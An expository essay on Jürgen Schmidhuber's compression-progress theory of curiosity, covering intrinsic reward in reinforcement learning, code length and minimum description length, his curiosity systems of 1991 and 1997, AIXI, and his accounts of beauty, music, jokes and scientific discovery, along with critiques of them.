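# Compression progress as a theory of curiosity, creativity and intrinsic motivation

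## Reinforcement learning, code length and intrinsic reward

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a learning system should receive a reward whenever it finds a shorter way to store what it has already observed. He argued that this rule also explains why infants explore, why a new song pleases and then grows stale, why people laugh at jokes, and what artists have in common with scientists. The theory of compression progress is therefore partly a design for curious machines and partly a claim about people. Rival theories would reward surprise, novelty or a change of belief instead. These differences are clearer in mathematical notation, which takes the idea of reward from reinforcement learning and the idea of a shorter description from information theory.

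### Agents and their rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that picks the next action based on what the agent has seen so far. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the goal as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Training makes an action more likely if good rewards tended to follow it, without telling the agent which action was right.

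This works well when rewards come often. In many problems, however, the reward is zero for almost every action in almost every situation, a condition known as sparse reward. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was the standard example for years. The player has to climb down ladders, cross a room and avoid a rolling skull before scoring any points, and an agent that starts by pressing buttons more or less at random hardly ever gets that far. As *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) explains, such an agent has no local sign of how to improve, so it never finds the reward and never learns.

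Language models trained by reinforcement learning have the same problem as game players. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to repair software and answer research questions over many steps. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Their baseline was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method that has the model attempt the same task several times and scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If every attempt fails, the average and all the scores are zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

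If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, the formula that *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses. With groups of eight, a task that the model solves half the time gives such a usable group in 99% of cases. The model learns least from the hard tasks, where it has the most to learn, because just under 8% of groups are usable at one success in a hundred attempts, and fewer than 1% at one in a thousand.

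Some ways around this keep the reward external, meaning that it still comes from the task or the environment. One is to give the agent help. Hou and colleagues had a stronger model write a short corrective segment partway through a failed attempt, let the weaker model continue from there, and trained the weaker model on the segments that led to success. On a fixed set of software tasks that the weaker model had at first failed, it came to solve 18.9%, compared with 8.1% with GRPO alone. Another way is to make the reward finer. *T1* (2026) describes agents whose complete successes were too rare to learn from, and replaces the all-or-nothing reward with a count of the individual checks that an attempt satisfies. With finer rewards, however, the agent may settle for partial success. Murphy's example is a soccer-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly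 instead of trying to win.

Both remedies depend on somebody who already knows a good deal about the solution, whether a stronger model or the author of the checks. An intrinsic reward does not. The agent computes it from its own learning or experience, with no reference to the task at all. In the usual arrangement, which *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes out, the agent's total reward is

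r = r_external + η · r_intrinsic,

where η is a scaling factor that sets how much the intrinsic part weighs. A very simple intrinsic reward is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has been in its present situation. That pays 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In a game that has so far paid nothing, an agent with this bonus at least scores higher for entering a room it has not seen. Designers often shrink η as training goes on, because a bonus that never fades changes the problem that the agent is solving, and can leave it with a policy that is good at collecting bonuses and poor at the task.

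Schmidhuber distinguishes external reward from intrinsic reward, which he also calls "curiosity reward". External means outside the brain, or outside whatever controls the body. The pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day therefore counts as external, because it comes from temperature sensors reaching a preset target and not from anything the bather has learned. He also divides the agent into a controller, which chooses actions and learns from reward, and a compressor, also called a "predictor" or "world model", which encodes the history of observations.

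### Prediction and compression are one task

Storing data without loss means giving every possible sequence of events its own string of 0s and 1s, so that a reader can recover the original. There are few short strings (two of length one, four of length two, eight of length three), so a sensible code assigns them to the most common sequences. The exact rule, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work of 1948, is that an event of probability p should have a code length of −log₂ p bits. An event with probability 1/2 has a code length of 1 bit, an event with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and a certain event has 0.

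A fair coin therefore takes 1 bit a toss to encode, and no code can use fewer on average. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, heads needs 0.152 bits and tails 3.322 bits. Because tails comes up only one time in ten, the average is 0.469 bits a toss. A thousand tosses then fit into about 469 bits, if whoever stores them knows about the bias.

A toss can have a code length of 0.152 of a bit because the encoder handles the tosses together, not one at a time. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes how arithmetic coding does this. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each outcome a slice in proportion to its probability. For the biased coin, heads gets the slice from 0 to 0.9. A first toss of heads narrows the interval to that slice, and a second narrows it to 0–0.81. Tails on the third toss narrows it to the top tenth of what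 is left, 0.729–0.81. The width of this last interval, 0.081, is the probability of the sequence heads, heads, tails. The encoder then writes a binary number that lies inside the interval. A narrower interval needs more digits, about −log₂ of its width. A decoder with the same probabilities can retrace the slices and recover the tosses. The encoded sequence is less than two bits longer than the ideal code length, however many tosses it contains.

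The slicing is mechanical, so only better predictions make the code shorter. Code lengths also imply probabilities. If adding a certain word to a text makes the compressed file 3 bits longer, the compressor has in effect given that word a probability of 1/8, even if its programmer never thought about probabilities. Delétang and colleagues used this to generate data with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. Schmidhuber describes a simpler case, a predictor that guesses what comes next without giving probabilities. To store a history using this predictor, one need only record when it guessed wrong and what happened instead.

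A language model assigns a probability p to each next token (a word or a piece of one), and the code length of a text is the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that this sum is the model's cross-entropy on the text, which developers minimise in training. Training a language model therefore trains a compressor. Such a model can also compress other kinds of data. In the 2023 experiments, Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, reduced patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format built for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, built for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%.

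What does a wrong prediction cost? Suppose someone takes the biased coin to be fair. They pay 1 bit a toss where 0.469 would do, a waste of 0.531 bits. The general measure of this waste is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For data that follow a distribution P and a code built for a distribution Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

the average number of extra bits per observation. It is zero only when P and Q agree, and it is not symmetric: a fair coin, coded on the assumption of 90% heads, wastes 0.737 bits a toss rather than 0.531.

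Learning can therefore remove 0.531 bits of the 1 bit that our mistaken observer uses. The other 0.469 bits come from the coin's own randomness and remain however long anyone studies the coin. Much of the disagreement over curiosity is about whether a reward can separate these two parts.

### How short can a description get?

Computer programs capture more sorts of regularity than probabilities do. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then halts. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for all data, so it serves as a limit rather than something an agent could measure.

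In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald uses three 10,000-bit sequences to show how compressibility varies. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin and almost certainly cannot be compressed by much, since any code chosen in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits. The third has about four 0s for every 1 and no other pattern, and a code designed for that ratio stores it in roughly 7,200 bits.

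Whether data look random depends on the observer and the compressor they use. For example, a predictor that only looks for statistical patterns in the previous few digits of π does no better than guessing, yet a short program can produce as many digits as anyone wants. Schmidhuber's theory relies heavily on this dependence, since it ties what is interesting to a particular observer at a particular time.

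The principle of minimum description length (MDL) is a usable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) state it as a rule for judging a model by the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to describe the data with the model's help. The most direct version, the two-part code, encodes the model and then the data, and selects the model with the smallest total.

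The first term keeps the learner from seeing patterns in noise. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten. A model that includes the bias has to specify the number of heads, one of eleven possibilities, which takes about 3.5 bits. Encoding the tosses then takes another 7.2 bits. The total of 10.7 bits is more than the 10 needed to list the tosses directly, so MDL selects the fair coin. With 800 heads in a thousand tosses, the proportion is the same, but specifying the bias takes about 10 bits and encoding the tosses 722. The total of about 732 bits is less than the 1,000 needed for the direct list, so MDL selects the biased coin.

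For large neural networks, the first term can make up almost all of the total. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. When they also counted the model's parameters, at two bytes each, the figure rose to 1,408.9%, or about fourteen times the original size. A gigabyte of text is too small for the savings from compression to offset the size of the model, so the result does not show that Llama 2 learned nothing about English.

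The prequential code avoids sending the model's parameters. The sender, like an agent that learns as it goes, encodes each batch of data with a model trained only on the earlier batches. The receiver starts from the same untrained network and runs the same training procedure on the data received so far, so it always has the same model as the sender. The early batches take more bits to encode because the model has had little training. Yang and colleagues use this excess, the gap between the prequential code length and the code length under the finished model, as a measure of the model's complexity.

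### What should a curious agent earn reward for?

An agent's external reward may be zero for a very long time. Its compressor gives each observation a code length, learns from the observation, and would then give it a different code length. The designer has to decide what to reward the agent for. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) survey most of the proposed answers in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, and Murphy adds one about control.

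- Pay for novelty: the agent earns more in situations it has seldom met.
- Pay for prediction error, for instance in proportion to an observation's code length before the agent has learned from it (its surprisal).
- Pay for information gain, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the agent's beliefs before an observation to its beliefs after it.
- Pay for learning progress, the improvement over time in some chosen measure of prediction or skill; prediction gain, the rise in an observation's log probability once the model has learned from it, is one such measure.
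- Pay for compression progress, the number of bits saved when an improved compressor re-encodes the same history.
- Pay for control, so that the agent earns reward by mastering skills or by reaching many different states on purpose.
- Let other agents set the price, through competition or through the disagreement among several models about what will happen next.
- Pay for whatever people would find worth learning next, and ask a language model, which has read a great deal of what people wrote, to judge it.

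## Schmidhuber's proposal to reward improvement in compression

Schmidhuber reduces his theory to four parts. The agent stores its entire history of actions, observations and rewards. It uses part of the available computing time to improve a compressor of that history. Whenever the compressor learns to encode the history in fewer bits, the controller receives a reward proportional to the bits saved. The controller uses reinforcement learning to seek more of this reward. The designer can choose any compressor and any learning algorithm.

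Storing everything is the most unusual of these demands. Schmidhuber calls the data "holy" because an agent has no other basis for what it knows about the world. He argues that even a person could meet the demand. A human life lasts about 3 × 10⁹ seconds. A brain with 10¹⁰ neurons and 10⁴ synapses per neuron, using half of its capacity for storage at 6 bits per synapse, could record about 10⁵ bits a second throughout that time, roughly the data rate of a film at a reasonable resolution. This estimate shows that a brain would have room for such a record, but not that it keeps one. A machine could store the same record, about 38 terabytes, on a few hard disks.

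### Counting the bits saved

Let h(≤t) be the history up to time t, p(t) the compressor at that time, and C(p, h) the cost of encoding the history h with the compressor p. The intrinsic reward is then

r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

Both terms measure the encoded length of the same history, including the newest observation. One uses the old compressor, and the other uses the compressor after it has learned from that observation. The difference is positive if learning has shortened the encoding and negative if it has made the compressor worse, in which case the agent loses reward.

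The old and new compressors must be compared on the same history so that the reward reflects only the change in the compressor. Suppose an agent watches fair coin tosses, which take 1 bit each to encode, and then turns to a blank wall, which its compressor already encodes at almost 0 bits per observation. Comparing the old compressor's average on the tosses with the new compressor's average on the wall would show a drop from 1 bit to almost 0, and the agent would be rewarded just for turning its head. Comparing total compressed lengths at two different times can instead miss real improvement, because the history keeps growing and its total compressed length can rise even while the compressor improves.

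There are also reasons to test on the whole history and not just the latest observation. A neural network that adjusts to new data can get worse at old data, and testing it on the whole history penalizes the agent for that loss. A new observation can also shorten the description of old ones, as when somebody finds the key to a cipher and can read pages that had looked like random letters. Herrmann and Schmidhuber single out this kind of case as the most interesting.

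Schmidhuber offers two ways to measure cost. One is program length alone:

C(p, h) = l(p).

Here p is a complete program that reproduces the history, so its length l(p), like the total in a two-part code, includes both the predictor and the corrections to it. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives the example of an agent that models its surroundings as a three-dimensional simulation. The description length is the number of bits that specify the polygons and surface textures, plus the number that specify how the agent's observations differ from the simulated ones. The agent earns reward for adding a polygon only if doing so saves more bits in the list of differences than it takes to specify the polygon.

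The other measure adds the logarithm of τ(p, h), the time that the program takes to reproduce the history:

C(p, h) = l(p) + log₂ τ(p, h).

Saving one bit now counts as much as halving the running time. An agent can therefore earn reward by finding a faster program of the same length, which would earn nothing if only length counted. But the logarithm keeps the penalty for slowness small. Saving 20 bits makes up for running a million times longer, say two years instead of a minute.

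Under either measure, the agent's reward also depends on which language the designer chooses for the programs and what the designer decides the compressor knows at the start. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) fixes both before the agent acts in order to prove a theorem that covers only an idealised form of the reward.

### A thousand symbols

An agent reads 1,000 binary symbols, and its compressor at first stores each in 1 bit. The table treats the whole sequence as a single step and measures compression by program length.

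| Source of the symbols | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation of 0 and 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 90% 0s and 10% 1s, in random order | 1,000 | 474 | 526 |
| Fair coin | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The compressor replaces the whole alternating sequence with a rule, which takes 20 bits in this example. For the uneven source, which behaves like the biased coin described earlier, the symbols still take 469 bits and stating the bias takes another 5. Five bits are enough to pick one of 32 values, which is about as precisely as a thousand symbols can determine the bias. The compressor has nothing to learn from the fair coin.

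Another thousand symbols from any of these sources yields no reward, because the old compressor already contains the rule or the bias and the new one cannot improve on it. An exact replay of the first thousand also yields no reward, provided that the compressor already encodes repetition in few bits, as ordinary file compressors do. Otherwise, discovering that one stretch of data copies another would itself be progress, even for coin tosses.

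The reward also depends on when the learning happens. A compressor that finds the alternation after 100 symbols saves 80 bits. The agent gets no reward for the remaining 900 symbols, because the old and new compressors predict them equally well. It has learned the same rule as before from less data, but received less than a tenth of the reward.

If the reward were surprisal instead, the fair coin would be the most rewarding of the three sources, because the agent would receive 1 bit per toss for as long as it watched. This is the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching pure noise, such as the static on an untuned television, because noise never becomes predictable. An agent rewarded for compressible observations could fail in the opposite way, by staying in a dark room where nothing changes and a few bits describe everything.

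*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) uses a dark room and a screen of white noise as the two extremes of boredom. The screen conveys a lot of information in Shannon's sense and the dark room almost none, but neither lets the compressor improve. Schmidhuber therefore rejects Shannon's measure as an account of surprise. He counts data as surprising only if they contain a regularity that the observer does not yet know but can learn.

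### From errors to improvements

Schmidhuber first based the reward on prediction errors rather than compression. In his 1990 system, one neural network predicted the agent's inputs, and the controller earned reward in proportion to the prediction errors. This was meant to direct the controller to situations where there was most to learn. As the predictor learned a situation, its errors and the resulting reward would shrink, and the controller would move on. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) wrote that this approach optimistically assumes that a predictor with a high error will improve.

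Schmidhuber had already given up that assumption in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). He pointed out that in a partly random environment the controller would concentrate on the random parts, where the errors never go away, which was later named the noisy-TV problem. He added that some parts of an environment are harder to learn than others, and that an agent should start with the easy ones, so it needs to estimate how much further learning would achieve. He proposed encouraging actions that the agent can expect to improve its world model.

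The 1991 system had four networks:

- a world model, which predicted how the environment would react to an action;
- a confidence network, which learned how large the world model's error would be in a given situation;
- a value network, trained by Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much reward will eventually follow each action;
- a controller, which learned to choose the action with the highest estimated value.

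After each action, the system trained the world model on what had happened and updated the confidence network. The reward was the resulting fall in expected error. If the confidence network predicted an error of 0.5 before the update and 0.4 after it, the controller received a reward of 0.1. When the system observes pure noise, the expected error rises and falls without a lasting trend, and because a rise gives a negative reward, the rewards roughly cancel. When there is something to learn, the expected error keeps falling until the world model has learned to predict the situation.

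The test environment was a very small two-dimensional world of 100 states that reacted partly at random and partly by fixed rules. In the best case, the world model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell ten times faster with the curiosity reward than with random exploration, because the agent stopped spending time in states where it could learn nothing. The paper compares the new system only with random exploration, not with the error-based reward of 1990, so the result does not show how much the agent gained from the switch from rewarding error to rewarding improvement.

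In 1995 Schmidhuber, with Storck and Hochreiter, measured the improvement as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictor's probabilities before and after an observation, which let them express the reward in bits. But predictors of this kind model statistical patterns, and so miss regularities like the one in the digits of π. They also had to predict the agent's inputs in full, even where most of the detail did not matter.

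Schmidhuber's 1997 system addressed both limits by letting two modules bet against each other. Each could write programs in a general-purpose programming language and propose one as an experiment. The program might act on the world, carry out a calculation and end in a yes-or-no question about the result. *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) gives an example: if the program runs until it executes a special interrupt action, will storage cell 15 contain 5? When the modules made opposite predictions and both accepted the bet, the system ran the program. The winner received a reward of 1 and the loser −1.

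This arrangement gives neither module an incentive to stay with either boring extreme, the fully predictable or the purely random. If both modules can predict the answer, they agree and there is no bet. If the answer depends on a fair coin, each wins half the time, and the average winnings are zero. A module can make a steady profit only from a regularity that it has learned and its opponent has not, and that profit ends when the opponent learns it too. Running a program also takes time, which lowers the reward per unit of time, so the modules have an incentive to prefer quick experiments. The system uses an opponent's mistakes as a substitute for counting bits saved, so what earns a reward depends on what the opponent has already learned.

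Schmidhuber published the general theory between 2006 and 2010. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), he defined the reward for any predictor and argued for testing the predictor on the entire history. He acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no experiment had yet done this. In 2010 he reported that practical systems still used only parts of the history, for efficiency. The experiments of the 1990s therefore tested approximations of compression progress, and their success is only indirect evidence for the full formula.

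The main reward formula in the 2006 and 2007 papers has its two terms reversed, which would penalise an agent for learning. The loops in the same papers and the later formula have the terms in the correct order.

### Two processes and a late reward

In the simplest version of the theory, the agent acts and observes the result. Before acting again, it tests the old compressor on the history, trains it, tests the new one, collects the reward and updates the controller. This works in a simulation, which can be paused, but a real environment keeps changing while a robot processes its history. Schmidhuber's practical version therefore runs the controller and the compressor in parallel.

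At every time step, the controller uses the history to choose an action, carries it out and receives the next observation. It then checks whether the compressor has issued a reward. If not, it records an intrinsic reward of zero. Either way, it updates its policy.

Meanwhile the compressor repeats a slower cycle:

1. Keep the current compressor as p_old, and take a copy of the history so far, h_old.
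2. Calculate C(p_old, h_old).
3. Train on h_old to obtain a new and, with luck, better compressor, p_new.
4. Calculate C(p_new, h_old).
5. Issue the reward C(p_old, h_old) − C(p_new, h_old) and start again.

The calculations and the training may each take many time steps. Schmidhuber suggests that the agent could do some of this work during periods of "sleep". A robot might open a box in the morning, and its compressor might not find the pattern in what it saw until that night. The reward then arrives while the robot is doing something else, and the learning algorithm has to work out which of thousands of earlier actions led to it. Schmidhuber proposes an extra input that signals to the controller when an evaluation begins. This helps the controller match rewards with periods of time, but it does not identify the action responsible.

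The cycle can also produce a reward without any new observation, because training may find a pattern in old data that it had missed. Schmidhuber accepts this, and says an agent can have fun either by compressing known data better or by creating new data and learning to compress it.

Another difficulty for the controller is that each discovery earns reward only once. Repeating the same action in the same place will probably earn nothing, even though training has just made the agent more likely to repeat it. To show how learning can still succeed, Schmidhuber describes a world of red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains white noise. No box is worth opening twice, but the controller can keep earning reward by learning to open the next unopened red box.

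### The best possible explorer

The controller's aim, if there is no external reward, is to maximise the expected sum of all future intrinsic rewards,

u(t) = E[ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | h(≤t) ],

where T is the end of the agent's life. To do this well, it has to predict how its own compressor will learn, including how quickly each source of reward will run out. Standard reinforcement learning offers no guarantee of success at this.

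Schmidhuber defines the ideal with the help of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI does not know the laws of its environment, so it predicts with a weighted mixture,

ξ = Σ wᵢ μᵢ,

in which each μᵢ is one possible probabilistic law for the environment and the mixture includes every law that a computer program can express. As observations come in, the laws that predicted them well gain influence on the next prediction. AIXI considers the possible sequences of actions up to some horizon and works out the reward that the mixture predicts for each. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the whole calculation after the next observation.

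AIXI would be the best possible explorer for a given compressor if its reward were compression progress. The compressor can be quite limited, since only the choice of actions is ideal. Such an agent would lose interest in data its compressor had already learned to compress well, and in data that experience suggested would stay incompressible. It would also put off learning patterns that take more effort than others it could learn.

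No computer can run AIXI, because the mixture has infinitely many members. Schmidhuber uses AIXI as a standard for judging practical methods. He also points to a computable alternative, his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. It can make only improvements it can prove useful, and searching for a proof also takes computing time.

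### Why build curiosity in?

A universal learner such as AIXI, given only external reward, would find out for itself whether exploration helps and would explore exactly as much as it should. This raises the question of why the theory adds a separate reward for curiosity.

Schmidhuber answers that the proofs about universal learners ignore constant factors, which may be enormous. A real agent can execute only a limited number of operations per second, and it may have to wait a very long time for its first external reward. If curiosity is useful in most environments of this kind, a designer can build curiosity in from the start so that the agent doesn't have to discover its usefulness.

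Schmidhuber explicitly assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help an agent predict the future and solve the tasks it meets, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity might harm the agent. In 2010 he conceded that one can always design an environment in which seeking regularities makes an agent perform worse. For instance, a robot with one battery charge could use it all up on patterns unrelated to its job. His case for building curiosity in therefore depends on what realistic environments are like. He cites several of his own experiments in which the curiosity reward helped agents collect external reward faster, but these don't establish how often it would help.

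Even where curiosity helps, calculating the full reward takes a lot of computation. Testing a compressor on the whole history takes time proportional to the history's length, so frequent tests soon become impractical. An agent that tests each new compressor on its whole history after every observation makes about 500 billion predictions for the tests alone over its first million observations. Testing once every thousand observations cuts this to about 500 million, but each reward then covers a thousand actions, which makes it even harder to tell which of them led to the discovery.

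*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes an objective that combines a reward for learning progress, in Schmidhuber's style, with a penalty for computation, which a designer might measure in arithmetic operations, tokens of deliberation or learning updates. Under such a penalty, an agent should stop studying a pattern once the penalty for saving the next bit would exceed the reward, even if it could learn more from the pattern.

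## Beauty, art, jokes and science as compression progress

Schmidhuber's formula describes a reward for machines. To get from saved bits to human taste, he defines beauty and interestingness separately.

### Beauty and its rate of change

Let D be some data, such as a face or a melody, and O(t) the observer at time t. The beauty B(D, O(t)) depends on how many bits the observer's compressor needs for D. The interestingness I is the rate at which beauty changes:

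I(D, O(t)) ∼ ∂B(D, O(t))/∂t.

Suppose a viewer needs 1,000 bits to encode a drawing at first glance and 700 after a minute of looking. The drawing has become more beautiful to that viewer, and it was interesting during that minute. If it then stays at 700 bits, it remains beautiful but becomes boring.

The definition in *Driven by Compression Progress* contains a slip. Schmidhuber calls beauty "proportional to the number of bits required to encode D", which would make white noise the most beautiful thing of all. The rest of his argument needs the opposite, and a few lines later he calls the pattern with the shortest description the most beautiful. On Schmidhuber's web page *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, beauty is the *negative* number of bits, and interestingness is the difference between two successive moments:

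I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1)).

In the example, beauty rises from −1,000 to −700, so the drawing earns the viewer 300 bits of interest.

Even with the right sign, the formula would make a blank sheet of paper more beautiful than any painting. Schmidhuber avoids this by comparing only patterns that the observer regards as comparable, such as one face with another, but he doesn't explain how observers decide which patterns are comparable. Interestingness doesn't have this problem, because a blank sheet offers nothing to learn, and he identifies aesthetic value with interestingness rather than beauty.

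### Faces and drawings

Someone who has seen many faces can store a prototype face and encode each new one by its differences from it. A face close to the prototype needs few bits and so counts as beautiful. Symmetry also saves bits, because one half of the face predicts the other. Schmidhuber suggests that many people prefer faces like their own because they see themselves in the mirror every day, which pulls the prototype towards their own face.

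This example illustrates beauty rather than reward, because the observer has already learned from earlier faces. A typical face therefore looks beautiful at once but leaves the observer little to learn. By Schmidhuber's definitions, it should soon become boring, while a face with an unfamiliar regularity should hold attention longer.

Schmidhuber drew such a face himself. By his account, he divided the sides of a square into 16 equal intervals and joined some of the dividing points to make three overlapping grids, with lines of slope ±1, ±1/8 and ±8. He added finer lines midway between existing ones and reduced the height of the whole by a sixteenth. The eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth follow the resulting lines. The grid compresses the position and shape of the features but not the shading and texture.

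Another drawing, of a butterfly and a vase with a flower, consists entirely of arcs of circles. The frame is a circle, and its leftmost point is the centre of another circle of the same size. Each point where two equal circles touch or cross is the centre of two more circles, one of the same size and one half as large. Each line in the drawing follows one of these circles from one meeting point to another. A viewer who knows the rule only has to store which arcs the artist used, and most of them belong to large circles, which take fewer bits to specify than small ones. Schmidhuber calls such work low-complexity art.

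Viewers get their reward when they discover the pattern, consciously or not. Most people quickly sense that the curves fit together, though few can state the rule. The artist got his reward when he found a geometry that worked, after hundreds of failed attempts. Schmidhuber reports that people who understand the construction tend to appreciate the butterfly more. That fits his theory, but they may also be admiring how hard the drawing was to make.

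### Songs, jokes and juggling

A song is most rewarding when it has some unexpected harmonies or beats that the listener can soon learn to expect. The reward comes during this learning and fades when the learning is complete. A song that someone has just heard ten times in a row gives no reward because the listener's compressor already predicts it, and neither does a song with an entirely strange rhythm and tonality, because the listener cannot find the pattern quickly enough.

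How strange music sounds depends on the listener. Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop music, and Schmidhuber suggests that its structure is harder to detect. For example, the frequency ratios of successive notes often cannot be written as fractions of small whole numbers. People who have studied the method tend to like the music more, which he attributes to their better compressors. Alternatively, people who already like such music may be more likely to study it.

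Schmidhuber's worked example of a joke is that the "Four Big F's" drive all living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. After three words beginning with F, the reader expects a fourth, so "mating" takes extra bits to encode. The reader then realises that a familiar swear word would have fitted both the meaning and the letter. This makes the last word predictable from the rest, so the sentence takes fewer bits, and the saving is the reward. More generally, he says, a joke combines two familiar ideas that share an unnoticed regularity, so the pair has a shorter description than the two ideas have separately. If each idea takes 100 bits and the pair takes 170, noticing the connection saves 30.

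Schmidhuber sees the same pleasure in learning a physical skill. He learned to juggle three balls as an adult, keeping them up for one second, then two, then four, and in the mirror he saw himself grin at each improvement. He argues that the sights and sensations of his juggling were new data with a regularity to learn, and that the grin would disappear once they became predictable. But a beginner can predict well that the balls are about to fall. His control improved at least as much as his prediction, so a reward for mastering skills would explain the grin equally well.

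### Newton, Einstein and shorter codes

In physics, laws compress records of observations. For example, 100 measurements of a falling apple's height, at 20 bits each, take 2,000 bits to list. If the law of gravity and the starting conditions take 200 bits, and the small errors in the measurements take 5 bits each, the total falls to 700 bits. The law saves 1,300 bits on one apple, and far more when it also covers other apples, the Moon and the planets. Einstein's general relativity accounts for observations that departed slightly from Newton's predictions and that astronomers would otherwise have to list as exceptions.

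Schmidhuber reserves the word "discovery" for an unusually large gain in compression. General relativity fits this definition awkwardly. Newton's law already predicted most observations of the planets very well, so correcting the small remaining errors probably saved far fewer bits than Newton's law had, yet physicists do not consider Einstein's achievement that much smaller. Later observations that relativity explains do not add to Einstein's reward for finding the theory, because the reward depends on the observer's own history and he had not yet seen them.

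According to Schmidhuber, the main difference between scientists and artists is that scientists can state exactly what they have compressed. Newton could write down his law, whereas someone moved by a painting may feel the progress without being able to say which of their memories have become simpler.

### Is there an ideal mixture of order and surprise?

Earlier theorists also tried to measure what makes a work pleasing. In 1933 the mathematician George Birkhoff proposed dividing an object's order by its complexity. The philosopher Max Bense, who applied Shannon's information theory to art, argued for an ideal ratio of 1/e, about 37%. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne held that novelty and complexity raise arousal and that people most enjoy a moderate level of it, so very simple and very complicated works please them less.

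Schmidhuber's theory needs no ideal proportion of surprise, because the same song can be bewildering, then absorbing, then dull as the listener learns. It also predicts a preference for songs between the predictable and the bewildering, but which songs those are depends on what the listener already knows. This gives it only a limited advantage, because some earlier theorists also measured surprise relative to the observer's knowledge. Measured that way, the proportion of surprise in a song falls with every hearing, so their theories predict boredom too.

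The theories do make different predictions about data that stay partly random. Suppose each note in a melody is high with probability 90% and otherwise low, like the biased coin described earlier. Even after the listener learns the bias, each note carries 0.469 bits on average. If the ideal amount of surprise is near this level, the theory based on that ideal predicts that the melody will stay pleasing indefinitely. Schmidhuber's theory predicts that it will be interesting only while the listener is learning the bias.

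### What the theory adds and what it leaves out

The theory is more specific than the idea that people enjoy learning. Memorising a page of random digits is learning, but it yields no compression, because the digits take as many bits in the model as on the page. The theory also implies that enjoyment should be greatest when a person's predictions are improving fastest, and should vanish when the improvement stops. To test this, Schmidhuber proposes asking people to predict sequences with hidden patterns and to rate their enjoyment as they improve.

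His examples don't test this, because he doesn't measure anyone's compressor. Whether a listener loves or hates a difficult piece, one can explain the reaction by saying that they could or couldn't learn its pattern. Laboratory studies of musical and visual taste, covered in a later section, try to avoid this circularity by estimating predictability separately from liking.

Schmidhuber sets some pleasures aside as external rewards. A song may move someone because it was playing during their first kiss, and an artist may work for praise or money. This exclusion is consistent, but it lets defenders of the theory explain away any liking that does not fit by attributing it to emotion or status.

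Favourite works are a more serious problem. Many people return for decades to a song they know by heart. They may still be noticing new details, though this is much less plausible for a lullaby than for a symphony. They may be relearning parts they had forgotten, but under Schmidhuber's formula an agent loses reward when its compressor gets worse, so relearning only restores the reward lost by forgetting. Or they may find the song beautiful but no longer interesting. Schmidhuber allows for this, but his theory then doesn't explain why they play the song again.

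The formula also ignores subject matter, since a saved bit counts the same whether the data describe a friend's love life or a tram timetable. In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, Looks argues that people weight progress by the importance of the data. He points to people's interest in faces and personal relationships, and suggests that even music and mathematics matter to them because they grow out of bodily experience. He was responding to an example of a computer-generated sequence that allows enormous compression progress but would bore almost everyone. His weights make the theory a more believable account of people, but they have to come from something other than compression.

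#### Do jokes need more than a surprise that makes sense?

Incongruity theories hold that people laugh when something violates their expectations. Schmidhuber says that earlier accounts, including the linguist Victor Raskin's of 1985, emphasise surprise but leave out the discovery of a new pattern, and so cannot explain why white noise is not funny. But Raskin requires the text of a joke to fit two opposed interpretations, and other versions require the listener to resolve the incongruity. White noise meets neither requirement, so these theories can also explain why it is not funny.

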